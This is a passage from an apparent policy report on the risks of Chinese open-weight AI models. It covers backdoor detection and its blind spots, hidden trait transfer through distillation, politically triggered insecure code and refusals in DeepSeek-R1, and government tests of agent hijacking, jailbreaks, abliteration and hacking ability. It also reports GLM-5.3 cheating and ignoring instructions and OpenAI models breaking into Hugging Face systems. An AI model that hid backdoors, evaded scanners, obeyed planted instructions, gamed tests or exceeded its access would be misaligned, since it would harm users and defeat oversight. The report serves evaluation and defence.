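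Next, the scanner checks how the model reacts to each fragment. A real trigger tends to make the answers less varied and very different from normal ones. It also affects the attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next token, so that the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds the ten most suspicious fragments to ordinary questions and looks for a sharp change in behaviour.

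Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass 13 in a row about once in 18 attempts. False alarms matter a great deal if backdoors are rare. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, and the scanner caught 88% of those but also flagged 1% of the clean ones, only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

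The experiments also showed that many triggers work without an exact match. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off backdoors. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond to a narrower range of triggers.

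The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a hosted service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several. It can find suspicious fragments without prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the final step, scoring those fragments, depends on the type of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that slanted political answers would need its own score.

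*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea that backdoored models reproduce their triggers in their output. Its backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional world rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples from the model related to the backdoor. The samples came from plain random generation, not Microsoft's full procedure, so they don't measure how often Microsoft's scanner fails. But they suggest that a trigger defined by tone is much less likely to appear in a model's output than a fixed string.

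*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of test cases, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The inspector knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The simplest method did best. It inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time into test prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

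But Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. An inspector could do the same for any single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but the number of possible phrases quickly grows too large to test. More sophisticated methods, which search automatically for text that provokes the behaviour, never found the trigger, only jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse). One type of backdoor had no trigger word. The model became hostile whenever a particular famous person came up, so an inspector who didn't already suspect that name would have had little to search for.

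Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they did find some indirect warning signs. Some of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by as much as 10%. Planting the backdoors did not always work. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the backdoor about the famous person succeeded every time, but one meant to make answers negative in general succeeded only 8% of the time.

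Other recent methods have similar limits. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector knew the harmful behaviour and searched for a meaningful trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, the weights still contained traces of the trigger, but its selection rule no longer picked out the trigger.

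A scan that finds a working trigger is therefore much more informative than one that finds nothing. Anyone with the weights can test the trigger to check the finding. A clean result mostly shows that the model lacks the kinds of backdoor the method can find, and an attacker who knows the method may have chosen another kind.

### What passes to derivative models

American companies often import Chinese models in order to change them, so it matters whether a backdoor would survive the changes. Further training starts from the original weights, including any backdoor they contain, and experiments by Hubinger's and Souly's teams suggest that it will weaken some backdoors and leave others in place. Cutting out parts of a model, which developers sometimes do to make it cheaper to run, is no more dependable a way to remove backdoors. When Hughes and colleagues cut half of the components that handle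 attention, a backdoor that disabled refusals worked about 10% of the time instead of 21%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general-knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers negative became stronger in the most heavily cut models.

With distillation, removing anything suspicious from the old model's answers before training the new model on them may not be enough to stop hidden behaviour from passing between them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model only on those numbers. The student began to favour owls too. In their fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the share of students' answers that named the owl as their favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%.

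Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly antisocial after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of comparison models. A student trained instead on the teacher's written solutions to school mathematics problems gave such answers about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for comparison models, even though the researchers had removed wrong solutions and any sign of hostility.

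The trait passed reliably only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the two models begin with identical weights and the teacher changes slightly, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher will generally move the student's weights in the same direction, whatever the imitation data are about. In an interview with VentureBeat, Cloud suggested using teachers and students from different model families as a precaution.

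In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA uses less computing power to fine-tune a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the open-weight models they studied, the effect was strongest for add-ons of a certain size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions given to the model before each conversation. In one experiment with Qwen, training raised the share of answers naming the wolf from 9% to 50% when the instructions in the test matched those in training. With no instructions, the share was only 13%.

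This makes accidental transfer less worrying, but companies use LoRA because it is cheap, and many leave a model's default instructions in place. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine how OpenAI fine-tunes the GPT models that gave Cloud's team its clearest results. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals are simple traits and that the mechanism needs more study.

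Later work has extended the effect and found possible defences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points after training on faithful paraphrases of text unrelated to dolphins. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a modified design to pass attitudes between different model families even when the data was filtered. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detects and blocks the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task.

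This bears on Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, because the security case for treating distilled models as derivatives depends on which model taught which. Hidden transfer is a realistic possibility if a company trains a small Qwen on the answers of a larger model built from the same base. DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama on answers from R1, which comes from a different family, so the effect that Cloud and colleagues found would probably not occur there. A student can still learn whatever its teacher does openly. In either case, reading the training data may not be enough, so a buyer needs the model's provenance (who trained it, from what base model and on what data).

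### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The experiments so far used backdoors that researchers had planted. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike instead tested a Chinese model as its developer released it. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights of the full DeepSeek-R1, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as that it was a bank or was based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, which came to 30,250 prompts for each model in the study.

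Without any added details in the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. In one version, anyone could open the administrator's page because R1 had written no working login check. The same request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

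R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. Since the researchers used the raw weights, the refusals must come from the model's training.

The refusals are clear evidence that political training affected R1's programming work, but the evidence on security flaws is weaker. R1 gave 250 answers for each combination of words (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% corresponds to 68 flawed answers, about 20 more than the baseline. Even if none of the words mattered, around six of the 120 combinations would differ from the baseline at the usual 5% significance level. CrowdStrike doesn't describe a correction for this. To detect a rise from 19% to 27% four times out of five, a tester would need about 400 answers with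 the added words and 400 without.

Grading is another source of error. A separate language model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its mistakes would matter most if the political words influenced it too. But the effects clustered around subjects that are sensitive in China, which chance alone would not explain well.

CrowdStrike also tested the version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. This supports the original finding but is not an independent replication, because the same team used the same method for both tests. The result also suggests that biases can pass to a model from another family. CrowdStrike did not investigate how, but simple imitation is the more likely route, because the Llama model was trained directly on R1's written answers.

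CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow Communist Party values may have led the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Emergent misalignment also produced the antisocial teacher model in Cloud's experiment. Alternatively, an unusual or emotive context might simply make a model's code worse. A good check would be to give American models the same tasks with subjects that their developers have trained them to handle cautiously.

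The innocent explanation is not certain, because a government that wanted to break into Tibetan or Uyghur organisations would welcome less secure code. But the shift would make a poor backdoor, because it is small and its triggers are among the first words a suspicious tester would try. Hubinger's planted trigger, by comparison, increased flaws by up to five times.

Whether the bias is accidental or deliberate makes little practical difference to a company that uses R1. A developer working for a Tibetan charity could get worse code either way, so the company should test the model with the kinds of prompt it will use. The cause matters more for policy, since an accidental bias calls for a warning or a better model, while a deliberate backdoor would justify removing the developer's products.

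### Comparing the risk with American models

None of these experiments found a deliberate backdoor in a model as released by a major Chinese developer. Researchers inserted the backdoors in the Qwen models used in the detection studies. The lack of findings is only modest reassurance, because the methods miss many kinds of backdoor and most of the studies did not look for one in released models.

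A Chinese developer would also have reasons not to use open weights for an attack. Anyone can keep the file and examine it years later with better tools, and discovery would damage the developer's business worldwide. With a hosted service, the developer can instead briefly give one customer different answers and leave no file to inspect.

The case for treating Chinese models as riskier therefore depends more on motive and opportunity than on test results. The Chinese government can put legal pressure on companies, and it has an interest in American networks. This does not show that any particular model has a backdoor, but it is a reasonable basis for caution in a power station or a ministry, where even a small chance of one could be too much.

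American models share several of these risks. Their developers also collect text from the web, where outsiders can plant documents, and an employee with access to the training data could plant a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues mention a domestic version of the worry, that a model might be secretly loyal to a particular person. Bias towards whoever controls a model isn't confined to China either. Uren (2025) covered CrowdStrike's results in Lawfare under a headline saying that DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok "Both Toe the Party Line".

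In one respect, Chinese open-weight models are easier to check than the leading American ones. A laboratory in Ohio can download Qwen and apply Microsoft's method, or a better one developed later, without asking Alibaba. It could not do the same with the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic unless the company gave it access to the weights.

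## What government tests of Chinese models measured

The American government has tested Chinese models since 2025, mainly to find out how capable they are and how easily people can misuse or manipulate them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. NIST's newest notices use the initials CAISSI. The administration's AI Action Plan directs the center to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in them.

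### DeepSeek's models in September 2025

CAISI's first report compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed similarly at a 35% lower cost on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.

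The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. In CAISI's simulations, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. A company deciding whether an agent may read its customers' email would also need the underlying rates, because a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

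CAISI also used a common jailbreak to send the models overtly malicious requests. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, while the American models answered 8%. A buyer may reasonably care more about hijacking, which mostly endangers the company that runs the agent, and a government may care more about jailbreaking, which helps someone harm other people.

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. R1 came out that month, so the rise started from a low base.

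### Kimi K2 Thinking and the language of the question

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI published its findings the next month. CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The individual scores were more uneven. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, K2 Thinking scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, both scored 40.0%. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. It had few users, and a month after release its Hugging Face downloads were only a tenth of R1's at the same point.

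CAISI's more useful result concerned censorship. It asked models politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the average share of Communist Party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. For K2 Thinking the share was about 26% in Chinese, close to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have found little censorship. An American bank with an English-language chatbot might never notice the difference, but a company summarising news for Chinese-speaking readers probably would. The scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

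A model can censor by refusing to answer as well as by repeating talking points. For *R1dacted* (2025), Ali Naseh and colleagues, academic researchers in the United States, collected politically sensitive prompts that R1 refused and other models answered. They concluded that the refusals probably came from choices made in training. CrowdStrike's tests of the raw R1 weights also suggest this. Someone who downloads a model to avoid the filters in the developer's app may therefore still get much of the censorship, although further training can reduce it.

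### How CAISI turns many benchmarks into one score

By 2026 CAISI was summarising each model's capability in a single number. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students and exam questions on one scale. Each model gets a capability c and each task a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(d − c)/400</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, so its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 1. Each 400 points of extra capability multiplies the odds by ten, so a model 400 points higher would solve about 91% of such tasks. A model 200 points lower has its odds divided by the square root of ten, which gives about 0.316, so it would solve 0.316 / 1.316, or about 24%.

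Software adjusts the estimates of capability and difficulty until the predicted results match the real ones as closely as possible. This lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. It also lets CAISI estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a sample of its tasks.

The method assumes that one kind of ability explains success on every task, but real models are better at some kinds of task than others. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Those scores imply that V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. But the gap between their success rates was 39 percentage points on hacking puzzles, seven on repairing real software and no more than three on any of the mathematics tests. A company that wants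 help with statistics would hardly notice a difference between the two models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results showed it matching models only two months old. The difference came mainly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and worse on several that DeepSeek did not report, including two whose questions are not public. One of these is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

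Private questions guard against contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions or answers in training, but outsiders cannot check them for errors or bias. CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results, which partly addresses this concern. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to check that it had set up the model properly.

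Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines benchmarks in a similar way, provides some outside support for the size of the gap. It estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The two estimates use some of the same public benchmarks, so they are not fully independent.

The 2025 finding on cost reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved and used the developers' list prices. A company that runs the downloaded weights pays for its own computers instead, so its costs could differ considerably.

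### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall it was level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The equivalent gap for V4 Pro was eight months, but some of the two-month improvement may come from a change of tests. CAISI's benchmarks for GLM-5.2 did not include ARC-AGI-2, the abstract-reasoning test on which V4 Pro had done badly, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench.

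CAISI tested hijacking in a simulated office, where agents worked with invented emails, calendars and documents. The tests combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the attacker's instructions. For each model and combination, CAISI took 31 attacks published online, tried them on one set of cases, then measured the most successful one on new cases. None of the 31 attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

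Resistance to published attacks is only limited reassurance, because developers can train a model to resist them. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that invents attacks, tests them and tries to improve them. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so it gives a rough ranking and little idea of how an agent would fare in a real office.

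The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. With so few questions, each answer changes the result by more than three percentage points. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attack code step by step, without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded how fully it answered but did not check whether the answers were correct.

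### Does a model's country predict its security?

The hijacking results for R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 differ sharply, but they come from reports nine months apart and have no common scale. The comparison within the 2026 report is better evidence. CAISI gave the same tests to three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and described GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust than the others (CAISI, 2026). The assumption that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been roughly right for DeepSeek in 2025 but wrong for GLM-5.2 against the public attacks. Resistance to hijacking depends too much on the developer and version for a buyer to rely on a model's country of origin instead of testing it.

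In the 2026 security tests, the American models were all closed and the Chinese models all had open weights, so differences between them may reflect openness as well as nationality. CAISI tested the closed models as the public gets them, with any extra filters their developers add. It tested the Chinese models without such filters, as someone who downloads the weights would get them. Each choice is reasonable, but together they make it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from Chinese training and how much from the missing filters. CAISI could separate the two by running the same attacks on an American open-weight model. It included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 comparison, but NIST's summary gives only averages for the American models.

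Censorship is different because China's filing rules give developers a direct reason to build it in. Even so, CAISI's censorship scores varied widely by model and language.

### Cyber tests of Kimi K3

From July 2026, the published tests concentrated on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, covers only that subject. The two bodies used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target.

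K3 captured 32% of the markers and GLM-5.2 captured 24%. K3 never reached the final stage, while the best American models reached it in about 20 of the 41 cases. The institutes also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that an expert would need about 20 hours to break through. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

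UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides a check on the American results, since a different government ran different tests. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst could manage to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI had also rated the two as similar in hacking ability. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months old. UK AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It is less confident in the longer estimate because it has only a few simulated networks, and it warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026.

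Attackers' costs are also falling. At list prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again. V4 Pro also got less far than the other models, so its attempts were the least likely to succeed.

### GLM-5.3 and a test that almost failed

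Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that on September 17, CAISI judged it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model.

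Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on the same model and at first got a very different result. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that grades an attack, so any working code it had written earned nothing. The institute then changed three settings at once: whether the model received its own earlier reasoning back, whether that reasoning stayed in the conversation, and whether the software explicitly switched on the model's reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. The institute could not tell which change had mattered most.

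Anyone who published the first result would have told companies that GLM-5.3 was harmless. The institute caught the error because the score was implausible. A smaller error, such as one that lowered a model's score by a fifth, would be much harder to notice. Government testers have recorded scores of 17.5%, 21.0%, 21.4% and 24% for GLM-5.2 on this benchmark, so small differences between models in different reports mean little.

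CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, which raises scores considerably. A model with a 30% chance of success on one attempt has a 66% chance of at least one success in three (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>). Z.ai's own figure was about 8.7, close to the Japanese figure, so the developer seems to have reported its model's hacking ability fairly.

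GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice on the target in seven of the 41 tasks and gained control of what the program would do next in one other. GLM-5.2 had reached that level in no tasks, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one. Running all 41 tasks cost about $680. However, 日本時事新聞 also reports the institute's warnings that V8 ran alone, without a real browser's other defences, and that the flaws were already known, so the model may have read about them in training.

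### Tests by Irregular and Anthropic

Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest openly available model it had tried. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once but trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) highlights this finding in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Cheating can inflate a benchmark score, and a company that gives an agent access to its systems needs to know whether the agent will stay within its limits. The same concern applies to American models, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

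Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and competes with free models such as GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. It also chose the attacks and tested its own product. The exact percentages deserve caution until someone without a competing product repeats the experiment.

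Evidence from CAISI and Z.ai makes the broad finding more credible. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's attack-building tasks, and Z.ai itself considered GLM-5.3 risky enough to delay. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help people defend computer systems, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after its breach.

### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

The 2025 DeepSeek report came with a statement from Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, an American developer who publishes modified open-weight models, accused NIST of presenting a political attack as science and said it had shown no backdoor or spyware. He has a point about the statement, since a lower score on a mathematics test does not make a model dangerous. But the hijacking result is a concern even if DeepSeek meant no harm, because any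 criminal can email hidden instructions to an agent that obeys them.

The choice of comparison models affects the verdict more than the wording does. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so a company cannot run them on its own machines. The American model it could run from CAISI's 2025 comparison was gpt-oss. In the table CAISI published with its K2 Thinking results, DeepSeek V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, including software repair by 54.8% to 42.6%, and loses on the two that test hacking. K2 Thinking beats gpt-oss on seven of the eight. American AI did dominate at the top, but among these open-weight models the Chinese ones were generally more capable.

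CAISI could reply that its instructions required it to measure the national frontier, and that it included gpt-oss for anyone who wanted the other comparison. Its later reports also weaken the charge of bias, because they found that V4 Pro had lower costs and that GLM-5.2 had better resistance to hijacking. The British results broadly agree with those reports.

CAISI tested different versions of the American models in different chapters of the same report. To measure capability, it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers cannot do. To measure security, it tested the public versions of the American models, with those safeguards on. Each version suits its purpose, but a reader who combines the best scores from both chapters will wrongly assume that customers can buy a single product with the full hacking ability of one version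 and the full protection of the other.

Hacking scores also need careful reading because a high one can count for or against a model. In 2025 CAISI listed DeepSeek's weak cyber performance among its shortcomings, while in 2026 the worry about GLM-5.3 was that it performed too well. The first matters to a company choosing a tool and the second to everyone whom a criminal with the tool might attack. A criminal abroad can download GLM-5.3 whether or not American companies may use it, so the score says more about how fast defenders must fix their software than about the risk to an American user. (Whether such tests should decide market entry is a separate argument.)

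### What the tests did not cover

CAISI's coverage became narrower after the first report. A dash in the table means that its published findings do not address the subject.

| Models and report | Capability | Cost | Hijacking | Refusals and jailbreaks | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind on almost every benchmark | American model 35% cheaper | 12 times the American rate | 94% answered, against 8% | Four times as many party narratives |
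| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Modest gain on V3.1 | – | – | – | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper on five of seven benchmarks | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About six months behind | – | No public attack succeeded | Refused open malice but built attack code | – |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only | – | – | Did not refuse attack tasks | – |

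These reports do not show whether GLM-5.2 repeats party narratives in Chinese or how easily K3 is hijacked. A company would have to test the models itself or wait for an institute to test them, by which time the next version will probably be out.

CAISI ran most of the models on its own servers from downloaded weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports this for the 2025 tests, and CAISI did the same with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was an exception because the institutes published their results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They ran only some of their tests on it because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". CAISI warns that security and safeguard results could differ on the developer's own service, which may add filters that block malicious requests or political questions.

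CAISI also left the models' built-in refusals in place. Anyone with the weights can remove these refusals through abliteration, which involves finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and editing the weights to suppress it. CAISI therefore treats its misuse figures for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound. A criminal who can edit the weights does not need a jailbreak, so better resistance to jailbreaks mainly protects companies that offer an unmodified model to the public.

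The GLM-5.2 report also does not mention any search for backdoors, and neither do the findings that NIST published on the DeepSeek models, K2 Thinking and K3. The hijacking and jailbreak tests would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. CAISI had the GLM-5.2 weights on its own servers, and Microsoft had published its scanning method five months before that report, so CAISI could have tried it.

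## Where user data goes: investigations of foreign AI services

CAISI ran most of its tests on downloaded weights, and those tests reveal almost nothing about what a developer does with the words people type into its own app. Investigators have to examine the live service to find that out. They can read the privacy policy, record what the app sends, look for servers the company left open, or use legal powers to demand documents. Researchers and regulators did all of this to DeepSeek in the first half of 2025. They have published far less about the apps of Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers.

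### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek's launch policy disclosed that it kept all user data on servers in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. The law professor Théodore Christakis writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that this version did not give the location, but Italy's regulator also cited it as stating that the data was stored in China. In the policy dated February 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it will "directly collect, process and store" their data in China.

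The data include users' prompts, uploaded files, IP addresses and device identifiers. DeepSeek keeps prompts for as long as the user has an account, and other companies in its group may use them to train models. DeepSeek may also give data to public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. American developers reserve a similar right, but requests to them are most likely to come from American authorities.

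A privacy policy can misstate what a company does with data. In its early policy, DeepSeek claimed the right to record "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help identify a person by how they type. South Korea's intelligence agency reported this collection as fact, and officials in Oregon cited it when they blocked the app on state systems. DeepSeek later told Korean investigators that it had written the clause while still designing the service and had never collected such data anywhere, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek then deleted the clause. The same policy omitted data transfers that DeepSeek was making to other companies.

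### What researchers saw from outside

Researchers analyse an app's traffic by running the app on a phone and routing the connection through a computer that records everything. They learn which servers the app contacts and, if they can get past the encryption, what it sends. They cannot see what the company does with the data afterwards.

NowSecure (2025), an American company that tests mobile apps, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app and published the results on February 6. The app had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending data unencrypted. When a user first opened the app, it sent some registration and device details, such as the phone's language and operating system, without encryption. It also encrypted some stored data with an outdated method, using a key that anyone could extract from the app.

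NowSecure listed prompts among the data at risk, but the unencrypted traffic it published contained no chats. Its list of server addresses shows that the app sends chats over an encrypted connection. NowSecure also acknowledged that many apps collect similar device data.

The app sent device data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network. A server's location doesn't show who can read the data, because a Chinese company can rent American servers and open the files from Beijing.

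Other researchers found code in DeepSeek's login system that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, as Fortune (2025) reported. They tested logins from North America and saw no data go to China Mobile, but couldn't rule it out for other users. In April, the House committee on China nevertheless claimed that DeepSeek sends American users' information directly to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The published code supports a narrower claim, that DeepSeek could send login details to a state-owned company.

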